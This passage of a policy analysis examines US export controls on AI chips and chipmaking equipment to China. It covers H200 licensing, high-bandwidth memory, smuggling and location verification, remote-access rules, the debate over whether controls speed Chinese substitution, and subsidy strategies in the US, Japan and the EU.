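| April 2025 | Licence also needed for the H20 and chips with similar memory or link speeds | None of these without a licence |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review below a TPP of 21,000 and memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes a second | H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes a second |

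Nvidia did nothing illegal in designing chips to fit the limits. Any numerical limit allows the sale of chips just below it, and the first two left out a feature that turned out to matter.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but it reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. At the end of July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible "backdoors" in the H20, citing American proposals to put tracking in exported chips.

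The administration then went much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20. The rule came with conditions:

- Exports of a product to China can be no more than half of what the seller has shipped to American users.
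- The exports must not delay any American customer's order or take up fab capacity that American customers need.
- The buyer has to screen its own customers, and the seller has to list any remote users linked to China and certain other countries.
- An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment.

The relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through America on the way to China. The US government collects a 25 percent tariff when they do, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

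In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had so far reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had been pressing staff to approve the sales faster, so American reluctance does not seem to have been the main cause of the low volume.

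Beijing also limited imports, and in August it let ByteDance and Tencent bring in some H200s one licence at a time. Each company is thought to have had American approval for up to 100,000, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. But the American rule eased restrictions only for users in China and Macau, and kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites elsewhere. A buyer that followed both governments' rules could have used only a small part of its allowance.

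Sales picked up after that. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each cost about $30,000, that is roughly 80,000 chips, with combined computing power equal to about 9 percent of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

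On 17 November, Nvidia told investors that it was no longer shipping these chips to China. Beijing had already been refusing most deliveries. Technopolis News cites the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise, who thinks the Chinese government would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better American hardware.

The H200 remains eligible for a licence, but Congress is close to setting a firmer limit on newer chips. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach three export bills to the annual defence bill. One would bar, for at least 18 months, sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. Congress had not yet voted on the package.

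Beijing's refusal of so many foreign chips complicates the case for chip controls, because we would expect China to buy them if it needed them badly enough to give Washington leverage. Chinese companies may still have been able to get better chips by other routes, or Beijing may have been willing to accept a shortage for a few years to be rid of a supplier whose government had changed its mind so often. The second explanation casts more doubt on whether chips can provide leverage for long.

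### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory is a separate case because Nvidia and TSMC do not make it, and two of its three main suppliers are South Korean. When the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted its export to China in December 2024, the bureau used the foreign direct product rule to cover stacks made in South Korea.

The control on high-bandwidth memory falls between a ban on machines and a ban on chips. It doesn't affect the processors China already has, but every new AI processor that uses this memory needs several stacks of it, so China needs a continuing supply, as it does with photoresist. However, Chinese companies stockpiled the memory before the ban, and those stockpiles have supplied much of Huawei's production since.

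Chinese makers have made more progress on quality than on quantity. Huawei announced in 2025 that its Ascend 950DT would carry 144 gigabytes of memory it designed itself, running at 4,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which began shipping in 2024, has 141 gigabytes running at 4,800 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek uses the 950DT for live traffic, which suggests that the memory works well enough in practice.

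Making enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the harder problem for China. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main maker of ordinary computer memory, aimed to start mass production of the HBM3 generation in 2026, about four years after SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease considerably by 2028. HBM is a very strong chokepoint now, but if that forecast is right, it will be much weaker within a few years. The chokepoint could last longer if controls on chipmaking machines keep CXMT from expanding.

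### Smuggling

The most obvious objection to chip controls is that chips are easy to smuggle. Nvidia makes millions of AI chips a year. A single chip can sell for tens of thousands of dollars and, unlike an EUV scanner, can fit in a suitcase. Detectability, as Sastry and colleagues use the term, applies mostly to data centres, and by the time a satellite photographs one in China, the chips have already crossed the border.

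Estimates of AI chip smuggling into China are large and very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power.

Prosecutors have caught only part of the smuggling. The US Justice Department announced a case in December 2025 in which a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, and workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, a few percent of the median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024 alone.

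Still, smuggling on this scale has not given China as many chips as it wants. Even counting smuggled chips, China has received only a small share of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022. Smugglers also charge more, and their customers cannot count on Nvidia for repairs. Export controls can therefore leave a buyer with far fewer chips than it wants despite smuggling, but they cannot be relied on to keep a few thousand chips from a weapons laboratory.

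Supporters of chip controls want to reduce the leak by checking where chips are after the sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require this through inspections, statements from the companies that hold the chips, or signals from the chips themselves. The signal method relies on physics. A trusted server sends a message, the chip answers with a secret code, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

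Maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds, and a smuggler cannot shorten that time. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret code and uses it to reply from a computer near the server.

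The chip industry has resisted the tracking requirements, which the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, recalled Nvidia representatives telling him "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm the remark.

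Tracking can show that a chip is in Shenzhen, but it cannot bring the chip back. Sastry and colleagues discuss a stronger measure, in which a chip carries a digital licence and slows down or stops if a regulator does not renew it. They warn that hackers could use such a switch to disable computers on a large scale, and that governments could abuse it. Chinese buyers would also have even more reason to avoid a chip that Washington could turn off, as the questions about the H20 already suggest.

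### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting one in Malaysia and sending its work over the internet. For years American controls dealt mainly with where the chips went and who received them, which left this route largely open.

Access to chips in data centres abroad seems to have mattered a great deal to Chinese AI developers. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which the United States has never allowed into China. An export lawyer it cites thinks the training may have happened in data centres abroad. This evidence is suggestive at best, since smuggled systems could leave the same signs.

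The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. In November 2026 the government issued a narrower rule aimed at remote access. The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

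According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

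The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. By comparison, Nvidia's licensed sales to China were only $2.4 billion in their best recent quarter. Some of the forecast loss probably comes from customers in the five countries with no connection to China, but the gap still suggests that Chinese companies had come to get much more of their computing power from rented chips than from licensed imports.

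Rented chips are easier to control than exported ones in that the owner can cut off a customer at any time. Sastry and colleagues therefore propose that cloud companies check who their largest customers are, as banks do, and make access depend on following the rules. These checks need not affect ordinary users, because renting enough computing power to reach the American reporting threshold for a single model cost at least $100 million when Sastry and colleagues were writing.

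The November rule's weak point is that it applies only if the seller knows who the real customer is, and a Chinese developer can rent through a company registered in another country. The limit of 12 million TPP also works better against training models than against running them. Training a leading model takes thousands of closely connected chips, but a company that only wants to serve users can spread the work over many small, unconnected sites.

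### How quickly chips age

Chips also lose value quickly. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that computing power per dollar doubles every two to two and a half years, so a buyer who waits four years gets three to four times as much for the same money. Critics can fairly ask why a government should give up sales and anger its allies to withhold something that will soon be out of date.

But ageing also means that buyers must keep getting new chips. The computing power used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023. At that rate, chips just sufficient for this year's biggest training run could handle only a quarter of next year's in the same time. Smuggled H100s therefore become less useful each year, whereas a smuggled lithography scanner could be used to make new chips for a decade.

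Officials have to keep updating the limits, because a fixed limit eventually covers ordinary products. Sastry and colleagues recommend a review at least once a year. They also point out that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach any given level of ability, so a country with too few chips to match the newest models can still reproduce older ones, including any dangerous abilities those had. Chip controls can keep a country behind the leaders for as long as more computing power makes better models, but wherever the limits are set, they can only delay its reaching a particular capability.

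## The case for continuing to sell

Refusing to sell a product gives the buyer a reason to stop needing it. Flynn saw this as a danger of controlling chips and thought that controls on machines would largely avoid it. Critics of the controls think this problem undermines both policies, because each refusal leaves the buyer less dependent. They think a government that wants leverage later should keep selling now.

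Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, make the most detailed version of this argument. Their report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes two ways Chinese companies respond to controls on chipmaking equipment. In "design-out", they replace an American product with a similar one from China or a third country. In "design-around", they develop a technology that makes the product unnecessary. Nearly all the evidence is about design-out. The one example of design-around, patented by Huawei and a partner in 2024, is a method for making finer features with older scanners, and it still requires DUV machines.

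Reinsch and colleagues support the ban on selling China EUV scanners, which only one company makes. They object to controls that bind only American companies and cover tools that China can buy elsewhere or soon learn to make, and they name tools for deposition, etching, inspection and testing. They suggest returning to the "sliding scale", an older policy that let China buy better machines over time as long as these stayed some years behind the best. Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded Reinsch and colleagues' work.

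The argument is that if American companies stopped selling, Chinese suppliers would gain customers, American suppliers would lose money for research, and companies in other countries would stop using American parts. The evidence for each effect is different.

### Customers for Chinese suppliers

For decades the Chinese government pressed companies to buy Chinese chips and equipment, but they mostly preferred foreign products. The state began its largest support programme in 2014. Even so, Chinese toolmakers had only about 10–15 percent of their home market before the controls, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026), which attributes the low share to weak customer demand. A fab that tries an unproven machine risks ruining wafers, so each fab had good reason to wait for another to try it first.

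The controls changed that calculation, because a fab now had to consider that it might lose its American supplier. Reinsch and colleagues cite an investor in YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, who said the company uses Chinese equipment if any will do the job, then looks to countries other than the United States, and if that fails develops the tool with a supplier. Companies also told CSIS that Chinese officials were making fabs buy most equipment from a list of approved domestic suppliers, even where this reduced the share of working chips.

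If this account is right, refusing to sell weakens two of the barriers that make a chokepoint robust, cost and tacit know-how. A toolmaker with assured customers can spread its fixed costs over more machines. Its engineers also learn by seeing their tools fail in real production and fixing them. A subsidy can pay for a prototype but cannot easily provide that experience.

ASML makes the same argument about immersion DUV scanners. In October 2026 its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would further restrict sales of these machines to China, would speed up China's development of competing technology. Zhang (2026), *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, relays the remark from Reuters in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. ASML has an interest in the outcome, since it expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales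 to come from China, but it also knows more than almost anyone about how hard its machines are to copy.

Nvidia's position is similar. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026), Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, rejected the idea that the United States can contain Chinese AI. The commentary agrees with him and calls for "running faster" instead. The customer's role is even clearer for chips than for machines. Huawei's software is one of its main weaknesses, and developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips have to help make it work, as DeepSeek did with its code for running its model on Huawei's Ascend chips.

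This version of the argument has lost support in Washington. Emily Harding of CSIS said in November 2026 that some policymakers felt misled by the claim that chip sales would hold back China's industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026). Harding objects that Chinese companies also learned from the sales, because they obtained the leading technology and copied it.

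### Lost sales and research budgets

Toolmakers and chip designers must spend heavily on research to stay ahead, and they pay for it out of sales. If China is a large customer, American firms that lose its business could eventually lose the technical lead that made the controls possible. According to Reinsch and colleagues, major Western toolmakers got 45 percent of their revenue from China in the first quarter of 2024.

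The best evidence on what export controls cost the seller is a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024). It uses the dates on which the US government added Chinese organisations to its export control lists, and a database of business relationships that identifies those organisations' American suppliers. It compares each supplier, from three years before a listing to three years after, with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no customer on the lists. Because listings came at different times, the study builds a separate comparison group for each round and combines the results, so that firms already affected by one round do not distort the comparison for the next.

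| Outcome for affected American suppliers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Share price, up to 20 days after the announcement | down 2.5 percent |
| Revenue | down 8.6 percent |
| Number of employees | down 6.6 percent |
| Capital spending | no significant change |

The fall in share prices cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion across all 156 suppliers in that part of the study. Suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared those customers would resell the goods or be listed next. They did not make up for this by finding new customers in the United States or allied countries.

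These are substantial losses, but the study does not show that American firms did less research. Research spending is not among its main outcomes, and Crosignani and colleagues found no clear fall in capital spending, which they take as a sign that the firms' long-term opportunities had not changed much. The sample also covers many kinds of supplier, and its company accounts end in 2022, so the study mostly measures the effect of blacklisting individual buyers, not the broad controls of October 2022. A model from the think tank ITIF (2025) links lost revenue to lower research spending, but it assumes a complete break with the Chinese market, which has not happened.

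The toolmakers' own accounts seem to show otherwise. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, written in late 2024, Gregory Allen found that the combined Chinese revenue of the three largest American toolmakers grew faster than their revenue from the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). The same was true of ASML and of the two leading Japanese firms. Like Patel and colleagues, Allen thinks the main reason was probably stockpiling. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese purchases would probably fall because customers had bought more than they could quickly put to use.

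Sales can rise despite design-out if the market grows quickly enough. Suppose American firms' share of a market drops from 40 to 30 percent while the market doubles. Their sales still rise by half, though they would have doubled at the old share. Reinsch and colleagues say this is happening, but companies have published too little about their market shares in China to confirm it. Allen's figures do show that the controls had not yet deprived toolmakers of money for research.

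They may not do so later either, if Khan was right that fabs elsewhere would buy the machines that Chinese fabs could not. Allen quotes Dassen telling investors much the same in 2024, that ASML plans around global demand for wafers and it "doesn't matter" which country produces them. That remark was about how many machines the world will buy, so it does not contradict Dassen's 2026 remark about who might be selling them.

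The United States could lose information as well as sales. Companies that supply Chinese fabs learn what those fabs can do, and Reinsch and colleagues worry that Washington will be surprised more often without that information. Their example of such a surprise is the phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip that Huawei released in 2023.

### Doing without American parts

Besides the foreign direct product rule, the United States applies the *de minimis* rule to foreign goods. This rule depends on what a product contains, not on how a company made it. If controlled American parts exceed a set share of the product's value, usually 10 or 25 percent, the seller may need an American licence. For some lithography tools the threshold is zero.

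A foreign company can escape both rules by removing the American technology, as CSET warned. One person in the industry told CSIS that a Japanese toolmaker was doing this and advertising its machines as beyond American authority, and thought the practice was widespread. Other foreign firms reportedly warned Chinese buyers that an American supplier might be cut off in future. These accounts come from people with a stake in the policy, and Reinsch and colleagues acknowledge that there is little public data to check them against. They also cite Japanese exports of chipmaking equipment to China, which rose 82 percent in a year to $3.32 billion in the first quarter of 2024, but Chinese fabs were buying more from nearly everyone at the time.

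The New York Fed study has better evidence that foreign suppliers gained. Non-American firms that sold to the listed Chinese companies had higher revenues after the listings, and the effect was stronger for firms in countries allied with the United States. The listed companies replaced lost American suppliers with new Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. The data count business relationships, though, and don't measure whether the new suppliers' products were as good.

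Allen defends the controls but agrees about this mechanism. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese customers were requiring toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of the supply chain. American companies also moved production abroad, at first largely to avoid the controls. Allen calculates that in 2016 the leading American toolmakers' equipment sales in China were worth 1.1 times all US exports of such equipment to the country. By 2024, they were worth 3.1 times as much as those exports.

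This third mechanism leaves China just as dependent on foreign suppliers. If a Japanese etching machine contains no American parts, Japan can still refuse to sell it to China, but the United States loses its legal claim over the sale. Its leverage passes to the Japanese government, which matters a lot if Japan wants to keep selling and much less if Japan has agreed to the same controls.

### China's plans before the controls

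The main reply to the critics is that China was going to replace foreign equipment anyway. A 2006 government plan already called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. A roadmap published in 2015, three years before the United States cut off ZTE, set targets for Chinese toolmakers to supply half of the equipment for 90–32 nm production by 2020 and 30 percent of the equipment for 20–14 nm production by 2025, and to build an EUV scanner by 2030. Allen concludes that no change in American policy would persuade China to give up on self-sufficiency.

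Allen illustrates this with nuclear submarines. If the United States offered to sell them to China without restriction, China would buy them, take them apart and go on paying for its own submarine industry. American shipbuilders would earn more, but nobody would expect the sales to widen the American lead. The example counts against the idea that selling always preserves an advantage. It fits chipmaking less well because a navy belongs to the state that wants self-sufficiency, while Chinese fabs were commercial buyers that for years bought foreign tools despite the state's targets.

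Allen's own evidence includes YMTC's campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, which began in 2019 and took up more than 800 people full-time at the company and its suppliers. No significant American controls applied to YMTC yet, but it was reacting to what had happened to other companies, so the early controls influenced firms they did not cover. Allen accepts that these controls made Chinese companies and officials more eager to develop local suppliers.

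But eager toolmakers still need components and expertise, and controls can cut off both. Until October 2022, American firms could generally sell components and expert advice to Chinese toolmakers. Foreign toolmakers also trained Chinese fabs, and some reportedly did research for them on advanced processes. The new rules stopped much of this help. Allen also compares chipmaking with solar cells and electric cars, which China came to dominate with considerable foreign help and without American controls to provoke it. Neither industry is as technically demanding, so the comparison shows that China can catch up when sellers cooperate, but not that it would have done so in chipmaking equipment.

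Allen collected figures on research spending by eight Chinese toolmakers to see whether it jumped after the controls. Spending grew extremely fast both before and after, and the growth rate fell somewhat after 2021. This is evidence against the simple explanation that the controls started the boom. However, the figures leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which may be doing some of the most important work. RAND, an American research organisation, funded Allen's paper.

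The two sides disagree on how much equipment China was making. Reinsch and colleagues report that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 21 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2023. Allen puts the 2023 share at 9.6 percent and cites an estimate of 15 percent from the research firm Bernstein. Later industry figures of 25 percent for 2024 and 35 percent for 2025 make 40 percent in 2023 look much too high. They also suggest that substitution picked up considerably after Allen wrote, which supports the critics' case. But China had by then been subsidising the industry for a decade, so some increase was likely anyway.

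A rising share does not by itself establish the effect of the controls, because no one can observe what would have happened if the United States had kept selling to China. In *Back & Forth 5*, a CSIS debate, Macchiavelli calls the controls a "self-inflicted wound" that reduces American leverage. But Macchiavelli, who worked on the New York Fed study, also acknowledges that there is little or no evidence on how far they sped up Chinese innovation. In reply, Girishankar and Borman call design-out a valid concern but argue that China would have advanced faster without controls, though they cannot observe that outcome either.

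Both camps doubt that selling again would restore China's old dependence. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, an early assessment that stresses the harm to American firms, says there is "no way back" to the earlier supply chain. Reinsch and colleagues think China would continue on its present path even if the United States relaxed its controls. Beijing's refusal of most H200 deliveries supports this view. The case for selling is therefore strongest for products that no government has yet withheld, and much weaker for those that China has already feared losing.

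The two camps draw opposite lessons from this. Allen thinks half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits, so governments should make China's effort as expensive and complicated as they can. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation at home.

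### Controlled and uncontrolled products

One way to test the critics' claim is to check whether Chinese substitution sped up more for controlled products than for uncontrolled ones. The test has to compare changes in pace because governments tend to control the products that are hardest to replace. China makes far more etching tools than lithography scanners, but it would have done so under any policy.

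Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, ran a test of this kind on an earlier American rule. In 2006 the US government published a draft list of 77 product categories that it planned to restrict if they were destined for military use in China. After a review it dropped 18 and controlled the other 59 from 2007. The paper uses data up to 2013 to compare Chinese firms that had been importing the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

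The controls cut affected firms' imports of the controlled products from the United States by 89.5 percent relative to the comparison group, and their imports of those products from all countries by 55.4 percent, so other countries replaced only part of the lost supply. The same firms then spent 49.1 percent more on research and applied for 41.3 percent more patents. Private companies accounted for most of this response, which suggests that it was more than a state programme.

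The results for Chinese suppliers of the controlled products are the most directly relevant to chokepoints. Their patent applications in the restricted technologies rose by 361 percent, while their other patenting did not change significantly. But the starting point was very low, and the increase amounts to about 0.07 applications per supplier per year. Liu and colleagues also had to identify these suppliers from 2014 tax records, seven years after the rule took effect.

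This is the best evidence that export controls can prompt the target to innovate, but it does not show that controls weaken a chokepoint. A patent application shows effort, but many patented ideas never become products a factory can use. Affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 percent relative to the others, so they had not fully overcome the loss. The increase in research spending also loses statistical significance when firms are matched more closely. The study leaves open whether the extra innovation lasted or made firms more productive. Officials also did not drop the 18 categories at random, since they considered military value, American export volumes and whether other countries sold the product.

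Repeating the test on the 2022 controls would be harder because Chinese fabs have also been replacing uncontrolled American tools, in case those are controlled next. A study could therefore find no difference in substitution between controlled and uncontrolled tools, even if the controls had caused all of it. It would also find no difference if Allen is right that the cause is a general drive for self-sufficiency.

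Comparing American and Japanese suppliers of the same uncontrolled tool would avoid part of this problem. Both should lose ground to Chinese firms at a similar rate if Chinese fabs are simply following a national plan, but the American supplier should lose more if the fabs are reacting to American controls. Reinsch and colleagues have asked the Commerce Department to survey toolmakers on how many Chinese tenders they win against Chinese and third-country rivals, and on whether they are also losing sales of older tools. The comparison would require these figures, which toolmakers have been reluctant to publish for fear of alarming investors.

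## Using the criteria to decide what to subsidise

Governments that restrict sales of chipmaking inputs often subsidise the same industries. They may want to keep a chokepoint they already hold, create a new one, or escape one that another country holds. Which items to subsidise depends on the aim.

The four criteria appear together in an endnote to Khan's 2021 paper. Khan considers a chokepoint more robust if few suppliers make the item "especially because of natural economic forces", such as high entry costs and economies of scale. An industry that would stay concentrated without government support is therefore a better source of leverage than one that depends on it. A government using subsidies to escape a chokepoint should look for an essential input that has few makers for no strong reason, because that is the cheapest kind to replace.

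### Keeping a lead

Khan wanted governments to compensate toolmakers for sales they would lose to export controls. An American agency would fund research at the affected companies, including Japanese and Dutch ones, in proportion to their lost gross margin. Gross margin is revenue minus the direct cost of making the goods, and it covers research, overheads and profit. A toolmaker that cannot sell a machine to a Chinese fab does not have to build it, so it loses only the margin, not the full price.

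Khan started from the $13.2 billion that Chinese fabs were expected to spend on equipment in 2021. Companies in the three countries would receive 94 percent of this, at an average gross margin of 45 percent. Khan assumed that sales would stay low for two years:

$13.2 billion × 0.94 × 0.45 × 2 = about $11.2 billion

The cost depends heavily on where the controls start.

| Chinese production lines cut off | Gross margin lost over two years |
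|---|---|
| All | $11.2 billion |
| 45 nm and below | $8.2 billion |
| 28 nm and below | $6.3 billion |
| 16 nm and below | $0.9 billion |
| 5 nm and below | Close to zero |

Khan says that this money would "arguably" leave companies indifferent to the controls. But a research grant is worth less to shareholders than the same amount of profit, especially since Khan would spend it on early-stage work that helps the whole industry, and might require the companies to share the results. The payments were also meant to make it easier for Japan and the Netherlands to agree to the controls.

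There turned out to be little to compensate, because toolmakers' sales in China rose after 2022. A complete ban would now cost them far more than Khan calculated. When Khan wrote, China accounted for 15 to 29 percent of revenue at each of the five largest toolmakers. By early 2024, its share at the major Western toolmakers had reached 45 percent.

Beyond this compensation, Khan would spend public research money on fields where the United States and its allies already lead, including toolmaking, advanced materials and EDA software. In 2019, the American government spent only $1.7 billion on research specific to semiconductors, while the American industry spent $39.8 billion.

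Most of the American subsidies that followed went to other items. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for semiconductor plants and equipment, according to GAO, the US government's audit office, and the largest awards were for fabs. But a new fab in Arizona adds little to American leverage over China. Washington was able to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei in 2020 because TSMC's fabs in Taiwan use American machines, and Khan expected every advanced fab to need such machines for the foreseeable future.

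The fabs offer protection against losing access to Taiwan. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) told the Commerce Department that Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nm, with the rest in South Korea. An earthquake or a war could interrupt that supply even if both governments remained friendly. The CHIPS Act is therefore mainly an attempt to escape a chokepoint held by an ally.

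CSET argued in 2022 that more fabs in the United States might encourage toolmakers to build more of their machines there, because they had moved some production abroad partly to be near their biggest customers, the chipmakers of East Asia. But subsidising fabs is an indirect way to keep toolmakers, which also went abroad to recruit engineers and because they had bought foreign companies. CSET also recommended tax credits for toolmakers and more green cards for foreign scientists with doctorates.

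Toolmakers did get a tax credit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*, it now covers 35 percent of the capital cost of plants that make chips or chipmaking equipment, but companies must start construction before 31 December 2026. A bill introduced in November 2025 would extend the credit through 2031 and clarify that suppliers of critical materials qualify. SEMI (2025), the trade association for those suppliers, supports the bill.

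Some smaller awards go to inputs that the United States lacks. NIST's *CHIPS Program Office Awards* (2024) lists up to $18 million for Edwards Vacuum to make dry vacuum pumps for fabs, which no US plant produced. Electronics360 (2026) reported in June a $500 million agreement with SandboxAQ, which uses AI to look for new materials that could relieve shortages in chipmaking. The pump award is a modest way to escape a dependency, since other companies already know how to make the product, while the materials project funds research that may not produce anything new.

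### Creating a chokepoint

In December 2020 Japan's Liberal Democratic Party proposed an economic security strategy with two aims. "Strategic autonomy" means reducing Japan's dependence on other countries, and "strategic indispensability" means holding a place in the world's industries that other countries cannot do without.

Photoresist, where Japanese companies already lead, fits the second aim well. In 2024 a state-backed fund completed its purchase of JSR, one of those companies, for about $6 billion. Japan is also subsidising Rapidus, a new company that plans to make 2 nm chips. If Rapidus succeeds, Japan will depend less on Taiwan, but foreign chip designers could still go to TSMC. The Rapidus subsidies therefore serve autonomy much more than indispensability.

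The European Union is having a similar argument about its own subsidies. *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, judged that the first European Chips Act, adopted in 2023, had underdelivered in funding and coordination. It urged the EU to seek indispensability instead of self-sufficiency. Three weeks later the Commission proposed a replacement, the Chips Act 2.0. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Chips Act 2.0*, the new act would support projects that foster the "indispensability, resilience, and prosperity" of Europe's chip industry. The member states and the Parliament still have to negotiate the proposal, so its terms may change.

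The draft EU Chips Act 2.0 would bring European subsidies closer to the chokepoints. The first act concentrated state support on fabs, whereas the new one would also allow it for chipmaking equipment and specialty materials, as Bits&Chips' *EU Chips Act 2.0 draft drops front-end manufacturing priority* (2026) notes. Europe is strongest in these parts of the supply chain. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?* advises lawmakers to build on ASML and on suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf, the German companies that make the optics and lasers for its EUV scanners. Supporting these suppliers would help Europe keep and extend its best chokepoint, because a rival scanner maker would need optics and lasers as good as theirs.

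Yet the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives highest priority to a leading-edge fab that would make AI chips, among others, with pilot production possible between 2030 and 2033. The Commission wants the fab because Europe depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nm. That is an argument for self-sufficiency, but by the 2030s Europe would have one new fab competing with several established ones, so other countries would have little reason to depend on it.

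Even where Europe is indispensable, the Dutch government rather than the EU has leverage over ASML's customers, so an EU subsidy for toolmaking strengthens the Dutch government's position first.

Creating a chokepoint from nothing is much harder than reinforcing one. The high costs and tacit know-how that protect ASML would also hinder any government that tried to build its own equivalent. The better opportunities are in technologies that no company yet dominates. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* calls this "pre-emptive shaping" and recommends acting before the market settles. The Chips Act 2.0 would do something similar by adding photonics, the use of light to carry signals in and between chips, to its main research programme. This is risky because nobody can tell in advance whether photonic chips will become essential or whether only a few companies will be able to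 make them.

China may be making similar choices. According to Trivium China's *Trivium Weekly Recap*, leading state scientists have published a framework for choosing which technology exports China should restrict.

### China's list of 35 technologies

In April 2018, the month the United States cut ZTE off from its suppliers, the state-run newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* began a series of 35 articles, each on a different "stranglehold" technology that China had to import. CSET's *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021) is a translation of the education ministry's summary of the series, and in 2022 CSET published a study of all the articles. The series was journalism, not a spending plan, but it is unusually specific about which foreign companies could hurt China and why Chinese companies had not replaced them.

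Only three of the 35 entries are solely about chips: lithography machines, microchips themselves and EDA software. Another four are used both in chipmaking and in other industries: photoresists, precision polishing, scanning electron microscopes and microspheres, which are tiny particles used in displays and chip connections. Including the radio components in mobile phones, which are also chips, would bring the total to eight. Most of the rest concern aircraft, vehicles, industrial machinery and medicine.

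The 2018 list has no separate entries for etching or deposition tools, and none for high-bandwidth memory, which is now the main shortage holding back Huawei's AI chips. A government that had subsidised only the items on the list would not have funded high-bandwidth memory.

CSET's *Appendix* describes how the newspaper and its experts explained each dependency. The progress reported in the last column comes from Zhang (2025), *China's self-sufficiency in 35 critical "stranglehold" technologies*, a newsletter's translation of an unnamed Chinese article.

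| Technology | Obstacle described in 2018 | Progress reported by May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
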